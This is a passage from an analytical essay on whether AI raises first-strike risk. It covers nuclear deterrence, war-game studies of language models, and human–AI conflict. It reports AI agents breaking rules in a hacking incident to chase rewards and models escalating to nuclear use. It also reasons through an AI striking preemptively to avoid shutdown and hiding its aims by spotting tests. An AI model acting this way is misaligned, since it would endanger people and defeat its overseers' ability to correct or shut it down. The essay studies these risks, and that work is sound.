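These obstacles weaken most of the usual ways of making a promise believable. If the United States broke a public commitment, other countries might be unable to punish it, and American voters might not object. Spending money to show good faith would not help either, because a government that secretly planned to dominate the world would spend the same amount to avoid an attack before it was ready.

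A more promising idea is for the United States to place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. This would penalise a broken promise even if nobody cared about America's reputation. But the assets would have to be worth more than whatever the United States could gain from domination, and Patell and Guest accept that this might be impossible.

The United States could also try to build AI that would refuse to help it dominate other countries. Developers already write model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. If such a rule worked perfectly, the United States could not use its AI for conquest even if it later wanted to. Special hardware might instead prevent AI systems from acquiring the most threatening abilities, but it could take several years to develop.

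Neither method is reliable yet. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to forbid. A rival would also need to know that the United States had not changed the system after an inspection or built another one in secret. And a system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that had no such rule.

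Inspections could also expose the secrets that keep the United States ahead. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race should accept weaker computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. They should also want companies to build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Someone who wanted the United States to win the race would instead favour well-protected data centres and a firm threat of retaliation.

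*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than race to AGI or try to restrict progress towards it. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack in order to prevent it.

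Patell and Guest think that several measures together might reassure rivals, though none would be enough alone. They see regular diplomacy as a way to negotiate the stronger measures and to find out whether rivals believe American promises. Without such contact, the United States might not learn that its promises had failed to reassure a rival until that rival had already decided to attack.

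## Would military AI make it more worthwhile to strike first?

An attack on a rival's AI programme would usually be preventive, but military AI could also make preemption more tempting in a crisis by helping one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Two political scientists expect much smaller gains. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than most people assume. Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that countermeasures would defeat a disarming strike even if a superintelligent system planned it. Rendall and colleagues cite his chapter as the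 main reply to fears that AI will neutralise nuclear deterrents.

### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

The attacker would have to destroy the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same time, before the enemy could launch on warning of the attack. Missile defences would have to stop any surviving missiles. Pimpale thinks this has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible.

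Fearon's condition for peace can be used to estimate how reliable the strike would have to be. Suppose the side that strikes first has a 95% chance of winning and the other side has a 5% chance. A deal can last only if each side expects losses from attacking equal to at least 45% of the value of what is at stake. Suppose also that an attacker loses 10% of that value if the enemy cannot retaliate and five times that value if it can. A chance of retaliation of about 7% is then enough to keep a deal possible, so the strike would have to prevent retaliation more than about 93% of the time to make peace impossible.

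If the harm from retaliation only equaled the value of what was at stake, the strike would need to succeed just 61% of the time or so to be worthwhile. Leaders who thought their country's survival was at stake might see the choice this way. An improvement in AI that would be harmless in a minor dispute could therefore be dangerous in a major one.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because they are hard to find. AI might pick out their faint traces from the noise of the ocean. According to Pimpale, radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and lasers might detect even a stationary one in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

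Stupples, an electronic engineer at City St George's, University of London, also expects AI to make the ocean transparent, possibly in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. The same outlet describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reply that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines it hunted. DW reports that the Chinese developers hope to link future versions of their system to drone swarms and underwater robots, so the claim seems to describe an ambition.

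Submarines could deter an attack even if each had only a 5% chance of surviving it. If a country had ten at sea and their chances were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. That would be enough to deter an attack in both of the examples above, unless missile defences could stop the survivor's missiles.

The best evidence suggests that submarines will stay hidden for some time. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only using AI to analyse sound from underwater microphones would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This directly contradicts Pimpale's proposal, since cheaper satellites would not help much if satellites cannot reliably detect submarines.

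Stefanick (2025) adds that a navy can use the same technologies to protect its own submarines, and expects protection to improve faster than the threat. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied, which may also help submarines stay hidden. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China wants to challenge American undersea power with new technology but does not yet have the capacity.

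If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move them elsewhere. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies could not follow them.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Missiles on trucks may be in more danger than missiles at sea. *AI and ISR* explains that AI can search satellite images and intercepted signals almost in real time for objects that people would miss. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes an American project to use AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

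Israel showed in June 2025 how vulnerable mobile launchers can be. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in each of the next waves, as Israel destroyed its launchers and storage sites. But Iran kept firing, and its missiles were conventional. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to stop even the first wave.

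The defender could use decoys, disperse its launchers or interfere with the attacker's sensors. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) thinks such measures could be crucial to the survival of American conventional launchers facing China. In the nuclear case, Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, however powerful. Decoys would make the problem harder still.

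Silos cannot move, so their main protection has been their strength and the possibility of launching their missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. CSIS thinks China's reliance on new silos leaves it more vulnerable to a disarming strike than the size of its arsenal suggests. Pimpale says more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He thinks this could reduce a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

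### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every enemy weapon. Until now, building another missile has cost less than building the means to stop it. Pimpale illustrates this with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. He thinks AI could reverse this by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. The leading country might then pay $100,000 for an interceptor while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile.

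Pimpale's own figures give some reason for doubt. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million, three times as much as the missile. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper too, since much of their price also reflects engineering and testing. But his example requires a hundredfold reduction, and somebody would still have to make and launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

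The defender could also bypass the attacker's missile defences. Fearon points out that smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a frightened government might smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. These methods might restore deterrence, but bombs hidden in foreign cities would create dangers such as theft and accidents.

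### Disabling nuclear command by cyberattack

A cyberattack could in theory disarm a country by preventing its leaders from sending the order to fire, so the attacker wouldn't need to find its weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says artificial superintelligence might be able to overcome any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems.

AI is already useful for breaking into computers. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's model Mythos has shown that AI can discover security weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues cite two reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They treat it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, in pursuit of the rewards they are trained on.

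A nuclear command system would be a much harder target than Hugging Face, which runs a service on the internet. The most sensitive nuclear systems are largely air-gapped, meaning physically separate from outside networks. Agents in a test can also try many approaches and fail at most of them, but a government planning a first strike could not rehearse on the real system. It would have to block almost every route by which an order might reach a submarine or silo, and do so at a chosen moment. A test of whether AI can get into a network is therefore weak evidence about whether a disarming cyberattack would work.

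Malware can cross an air gap. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection, but it did its damage gradually, which would be useless in a disarming strike. Weisiger argues that even AGI could not reliably cross an air gap, and Pimpale thinks attackers are more likely to confuse or delay a country's warning systems than to take them over.

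The disruption from disabling communications would also be temporary. Fearon notes that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. He recommends stricter air gaps, strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He admits he doesn't know what would help if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system.

A more dangerous countermeasure is to make retaliation partly automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. Accounts of how it worked differ, but according to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most say it would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers who proposed in 2019 that the United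 States might need an AI-based system of its own. Such a system would make a strike on the leadership less attractive, but a false signal could start a nuclear war.

Cyber weapons might also make governments more cautious. Fearon observes that a government that doesn't know whether an enemy has penetrated its systems should be less confident that any complex attack will go as planned. Rendall and colleagues worry about a government that doesn't suspect it has been hacked and so enters a confrontation overestimating its strength. The caution Fearon describes depends on leaders taking possible hidden damage seriously, and leaders who want to attack may not.

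### Less time to decide

Cold War false alarms ended safely partly because officers had time to check them. Pimpale notes that a submarine missile on a flattened path could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI made nuclear forces easier to find, states would put them closer to hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

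AI might help leaders use the time they have. *Out of the Loop Again* suggests that it could make early-warning systems more accurate and less likely to miss a real attack. But there have been too few real nuclear attacks to train such a system on. As Horowitz explains, developers would have to use simulated data, and an enemy or a third party might learn to deceive the system. Officers who trusted it too much might also stop looking for errors and miss a false alarm like the one Petrov caught in 1983.

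Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the enemy is about to attack. A warning system detects 99% of real preparations but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100. When it sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 9%, well below the 50% at which a strike makes sense in Schelling's original game. With a second system that detects just as many real preparations but gives a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000, the chance would be about 91%. A leader who mistook the first system for one as good as the second would strike when the chance of a real attack was about 9%.

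Improving the system would not remove the danger entirely, because leaders would probably ignore frequent false alarms but act on rare ones. They would need some independent way to check alarms from even a very good system before using nuclear weapons.

Keeping a person in charge may not be enough if that person merely approves what the computer suggests. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* quotes a press account in which operators of Project Maven, an American system for identifying targets, approved its conclusions in rapid succession. The article leaves open whether this was a failure of judgement or the system simply worked very well.

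Here too, the best protection is a secure second strike. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are more confident in their second strike. The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, especially a weaker one that was falling behind.

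### Telling defence from attack

Jervis argued that states can feel safer when they can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Several uses of AI would make this harder. A network of underwater sensors could protect a country's own submarines or hunt another's. Missile defences could stop an unprovoked attack, or the few missiles a rival had left to fire back after a first strike.

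A US missile defence report has already included attacks on enemy missiles before launch. The New Republic reports that Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised this. She argued that it amounted to a first-strike capability, whatever the United States called it, and that Russia and China would see it as one.

Computers are even harder to interpret than missiles, because a data centre's appearance does not show what it is running. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage hopes that special hardware could confirm certain facts about an AI system without revealing its secrets. Governments could also limit the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike, and inspectors could count these more easily than software. However, Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to accept such limits, because it would be giving up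 an advantage its rival lacks.

### Tracing an attack to its author

Fear of blame helped restrain Israel from striking first in 1973. An attacker that could hide its identity might escape both blame and retaliation. Nobody could hide the source of a large missile attack for long, so anonymity matters mainly for cyberattacks and sabotage.

The Hugging Face attack shows how long it can take to identify an attacker. It ended on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might have to respond within hours.

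Anonymity might not help an attacker much in a crisis. If American command systems failed during a confrontation with China, American leaders would probably suspect China even without proof. The greater danger may be that a third party, or an AI system acting without permission, causes a failure that one government mistakes for the other's first strike.

Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how to report and explain such incidents. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning. The agreement would work best for accidents that both sides wanted to explain, since a government that had really carried out the attack would probably deny it.

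### How each change affects the first-strike condition

Some of these changes affect what a state would gain or lose by striking first, while others affect how likely it thinks an enemy is to strike.

| Change | Effect in the models | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds submarines and mobile missiles | The attacker's chance of winning rises and its expected losses fall | Decoys, dispersal and better protection for submarines |
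| A cyberattack disables nuclear command | The same, but perhaps only for a short time | Air gaps and backup communications |
| Missile defences improve | The attacker's expected losses fall | More missiles, decoys or other ways to deliver bombs |
| Leaders have less time | They may overestimate the chance of an enemy strike | Forces that can survive an attack, and independent checks on warnings |
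| Defence looks like preparation for attack | The estimated chance of an enemy strike rises | Inspections and limits on equipment |
| Attacks become harder to trace | The attacker's expected losses fall, and leaders may blame the wrong country | Agreements to share information about incidents |

The first three changes would require major technical advances, but they could make F − S, the gap between a state's chances of winning when it strikes first and when its enemy does, larger than the combined costs of war. The others could do harm with much less capable AI, because a government can fear a strike that its enemy has no ability or wish to carry out. But even a frightened government has little reason to strike first if it cannot destroy its enemy's submarines.

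If one country could disarm its rival but the rival could not do the same, it might get what it wanted by making threats. Pimpale expects this advantage to reshape the balance of power even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Fearon is more doubtful that such threats would work. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. The United States has far more nuclear weapons than North Korea but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

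### Mistaken belief in an advantage

Leaders act on what they believe AI can do, and they may overestimate it. Horowitz describes an early "hype" period in which people think a technology works better than it does, often followed by one in which they trust it too little. During the hype period, a government might attack with a system that was not ready. Its rival might believe the same exaggerated claims and strike before the system could be used.

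Michael O'Hanlon warns in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that new technology has often led attackers to expect a quick victory. His examples include Germany in 1914 and 1941, the United States in Vietnam and Iraq, and Russia in Ukraine. The 1914 example is doubtful, since Moltke did not expect to win easily. But *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, lists other wars that attackers wrongly expected to be short, including Japan's invasion of China in 1937 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

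Most of these attackers were trying to conquer territory or overthrow a government, not to head off an imminent attack, so the examples are better evidence that overconfidence causes wars of choice than that it causes preemption. None of the attackers expected nuclear retaliation. Fearon doubts that leaders would plan a nuclear first strike merely because AI had made it more likely to succeed. He thinks the greater risk is that each side comes to fear the other's strike during an intense crisis or the first days of a war.

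Weisiger argues that a better understanding of war should make leaders less confident. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have cost it much of its army, and even with the help of a perfect intelligence, Germany could have learned only that the gamble was a good one. An enemy would also adapt to AI weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones by using jamming and nets. Weisiger concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

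That condition could easily be met, because nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. This would give a cautious leader a reason not to try one, but an overconfident leader might never see the evidence that the plan would fail. The rival's fears would be just as hard to correct, because a government could show its rival the sensors it has but could hardly prove that it has no others.

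## Would AI decision-makers show the same restraint?

An AI system that made or advised on decisions about war might not share the reasons that restrained past leaders. Laboratory games show how people behave without most of those reasons, and simulated crises show what recent AI systems choose.

### People in first-strike games

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, could earn far less afterwards and could no longer hit back, so the attacker was safe for the rest of the game. They ran four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it in each other. Mutual trust made players considerably less hostile.

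Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, tested whether people would pay to attack another player when they would earn more by doing nothing. Under some conditions they did, to protect what they had left. The possibility of being attacked could be enough to make them strike, even when it was unreasonable to expect an attack.

If leaders behaved like this, preemptive wars would probably be common. But the victim in Abbink and de Haan's game cannot retaliate, and laboratory players have no allies to offend. Players who are strangers also don't have to worry about their future relations with each other. The effect of the small stakes is harder to interpret, because they reduce both the harm from being attacked and the harm from starting a war.

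A later experiment shows how much the expected losses matter, although it concerns preventive war. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) recruited 470 students in Nanjing for a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. The winner of a fight took all 20 tokens, but each side lost 5 tokens by fighting. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

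Attacking in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 tokens in that stage, and had no reason to give anything once it was stronger, so in theory the declining player should always attack. The table shows how often students attacked in the first stage of this game and of six variations on it.

| Version | Prediction | Attacked in the first stage |
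|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Always attack | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70% | Never attack | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | Never attack | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | Always attack | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | Always attack | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs each side 9 tokens | Never attack | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 token | Always attack | 71.8% |

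The students responded to incentives, but much less sharply than the theory predicts. In the basic game they kept the peace in the first stage 43% of the time, perhaps because cautious players preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. In the versions where the theory predicts peace, some attacks followed offers that were too low. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10, the other player attacked only 7.8% of the time.

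Letting players send messages halved the attack rate, even though their promises weren't binding. Keeping the same partner throughout also reduced it, which suggests that anonymity makes people more willing to attack. However, only the declining player could start a fight, so nobody attacked out of fear of being attacked. The students earned an average of about $10, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing millions of lives.

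### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could still influence those decisions through the analysis and options they give officials.

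In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in war games. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some models entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

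On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models chose at the same time from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident.

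In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or went beyond it.

| Model | Its games at or above limited nuclear use | Its games with an all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games) |

These figures measure how far each model escalated, regardless of which side went first, so they are not rates of first strikes. They may also slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne's scale places a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. Claude reached that threat in 10 of its 14 games and never went further.

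Gemini chose its all-out attack deliberately. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two all-out attacks to the accident rule, which turned less extreme choices into full nuclear war. However, some of his footnotes describe these attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices.

The models seldom gave fear of an imminent attack as their reason for escalating. More often they wrote about credibility, a closing opportunity or certain defeat. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". This motive is closer to preventive than preemptive, because GPT-5.2 cited losing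 the game rather than a coming strike.

### The first-strike scenario

One of Payne's seven scenarios does test preemption. The player reads that the enemy is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, and that whichever side strikes first will probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitates will be annihilated. A player who believed this would do best to strike, as in Schelling's game when an enemy attack is nearly certain.

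Gemini launched an all-out attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. Its stated reasons were that "the window for preemptive action is closing" and that GPT-5.2 had given a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. By Gemini's account, GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons, so Gemini's attack resembles the spread of an existing war more than the start of a new one.

Claude began its game against Gemini by returning its forces to their original positions. Its reasoning was that the intelligence it had received might be wrong, and that acting on it could set off the exchange it was trying to prevent. By the fourth turn, it assessed that both sides were probably mistaking defensive preparations for a planned attack. Gemini had also backed down in response to Claude's restraint, though Claude later escalated and won.

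Claude's doubts resemble those of the officers who dismissed false alarms during the Cold War, but a contradiction in its briefing gave Claude an unusual reason for them. According to the scenario, intelligence agencies had high confidence in the warning, while a separate description of the country called its intelligence moderate, "with significant gaps". Claude relied on the more cautious statement, and it might have chosen differently if the briefing had been consistent.

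### How much the design explains

The scoring in Payne's simulation favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear attacks weakened both sides' armed forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths. Fearon's condition for peace depends on the losses an attacker expects, so a simulation that leaves out most of those losses removes the main reason to keep the peace.

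The briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, allies would change sides if the player backed down. According to another, the player's government would be destroyed if it lost, and the player had to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons. The briefing for one country described its leader as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures, so Gemini was partly playing its assigned role when it called its own unpredictability a useful tool.

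Payne replies that models given the same briefings behaved very differently from one another, and that each kept its distinctive style whichever country it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but not that any of them would use nuclear weapons as often in a game with realistic losses. Payne also accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of a scenario, and that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding.

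Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have steered the models away from conceding, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring might also explain it, since a player that conceded while its opponent escalated would lose ground.

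### A newer test with a different result

Jensen and colleagues found much less willingness to use nuclear weapons. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose among not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times.

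Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

The two studies measure different things, which explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games of that length. But GPT-5.2 reached Payne's threshold in 64% of its games, so the number of turns is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Payne's simulation, models also had to respond to an escalating opponent and to losing territory.

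Frightening language seems to matter less than these features. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some questions saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or use significantly more often. The largest increase was about 8 percentage points. Changing the country made more difference, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

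Neither study had human players, so we can't tell from them whether a person in the same position would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with people, in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts and were strongly affected by how a scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive. Developers have released many new models since then, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's systems.

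### The argument for acting before a hostile AI exists

A model that advises a government helps one state deal with another. The problem changes if an AI system has its own aims and people are its opponents.

Some writers believe nobody could defeat a hostile superintelligence once it was running. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, therefore argues that the first people to control a sufficiently powerful AI must use it to stop anyone from building a hostile one. He calls this a "pivotal act", and his usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. The online essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* calls such an act preemptive, though it would be preventive in the terms used here.

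The essay argues that a pivotal act would be necessary only if two conditions hold. First, some form of attack must be easier to carry out than to defend against, or must allow a small advantage in intelligence to outweigh a large disadvantage in resources. For example, an AI might win an air battle against an opponent with many more drones. Second, the attack must be cheap or easy to prepare in secret. Nuclear weapons are hard to defend against, but governments have been able to limit their spread because they need scarce materials and large facilities. Governments could hardly limit the spread of a weapon that cost a few hundred dollars to make.

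If these conditions do not hold, many reasonably trustworthy AI systems might defend the world against a hostile one, but only if it is not too far ahead of them and they refuse to join it.

The essay nevertheless argues that the conditions are likely to hold, because an attacker can choose its method while a defender has to prepare for all of them. If there are 20 possible methods of attack and each has an independent 5% chance of favouring the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 64%. New technology would also keep adding methods, so a defensive advantage might not last.

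One reader objected that weapons which strongly favour the attacker have been rare. Russia, for example, could choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. The author answers that most attackers want to take something from their victims rather than annihilate them, and that people may overlook one-sided conflicts because they end quickly. The author is still unsure what to make of the objection.

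The attacker's freedom to choose matters less if it needs to prevent retaliation. Suppose people had 20 independent ways to hit back at a hostile AI, such as cutting off its electricity, and the AI had a 95% chance of disabling each. It would disable all 20 only 36% of the time. The defenders would need only one of them to still work, just as a country may need only one surviving missile submarine. This offers little reassurance if the AI could kill everyone before anyone knew an attack had begun, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

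### Bargaining between people and an AI system

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war, which Fearon helped develop, to a conflict between people and AI with broadly human abilities. He argues that two of the usual causes of war would be especially likely: people would find it hard to measure an AI system's abilities, and each side would struggle to make promises the other could believe, particularly if those abilities grew in sudden jumps.

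The long-run model used earlier shows how such a jump could lead to conflict. As before, permanent control is worth 10, a single year's control is worth 1, and each year counts for 90% as much as the last. Suppose people have a 90% chance of shutting down an AI system this year but only a 30% chance in any later year, and any attempt reduces their payoff by 2. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If they wait, they can have at most 1 this year. From next year, an attempt would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the system needs to leave them no more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and people do better by acting now.

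A system that could follow this reasoning would expect people to shut it down soon, which would give it a reason to act preemptively. States usually had to guess whether an attack was imminent, but the system could infer an imminent shutdown from people's interests.

Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI abilities grow, among other measures. In the example, if people's chance of success stayed at 90% in later years, waiting could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, slightly more than acting now, so neither side would have to hurry.

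The system's response also depends on what it would lose. In Schelling's game, a player who can survive an attack with something left needs to be much surer that an attack is coming before striking first. If developers stored systems they shut down and could credibly promise to restart them later, a system that valued its own survival would have less to lose by waiting. But an AI might care mainly about finishing a task that the shutdown would interrupt, and storing the system would not prevent the interruption.

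### Whether the reasons for restraint carry over

Concern for its reputation restrained Israel in 1973 because its most important ally would have punished a first strike. The allies in Payne's scenarios punish weakness instead, so when the models wrote about reputation, they often treated it as a reason to escalate. An AI system advising Golda Meir would have faced the opposite incentive, and these simulations give little evidence of how it would have responded.

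A system acting for itself would have reason to protect its reputation as long as it needed people's cooperation. If one copy attacked, people might shut down every other copy of the same model, so the system has more to lose than a single state does. This reason for restraint would disappear if the system expected to win so completely that it would never need people again.

Similarly, the threat of retaliation restrains an AI system only if the system is vulnerable to the damage and cares about it. Today's AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and technicians, so a war that destroyed these would destroy the systems too. Systems that could run factories without human help would be less vulnerable. In the Nanjing experiment, attacks became rare when fighting was expensive, because students wanted to keep their tokens. Nobody can assume that an AI system values its survival in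 the same way, or that it values human lives at all.

Doubt about the enemy's intentions may restrain an AI system less than it restrains human leaders, since developers say openly that they will shut down systems that behave dangerously. But a system that seemed to have found a chance to seize power could not be sure the chance was real, because researchers test AI with invented situations. If it attacked during a test, it would reveal its aims and gain nothing. That risk might deter a cautious system, though a more capable one could be better at recognising tests.

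Domestic politics has the least obvious counterpart in AI decision-making. A leader usually has to persuade ministers and generals, who may have different information and interests, before going to war. Copies of one AI model share the same training and might all make the same mistake, but they do not always agree. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times and found that it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

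With such inconsistent systems, the risk of a threat depends heavily on how many copies must agree to issue it. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 20% chance of favouring a nuclear threat. If three of them must agree, the chance of a threat is about 6%. If any one copy can issue it alone, the chance is 67%. Governments have faced this problem with people, as the Soviet Union did with its officers in Cuba in 1962.
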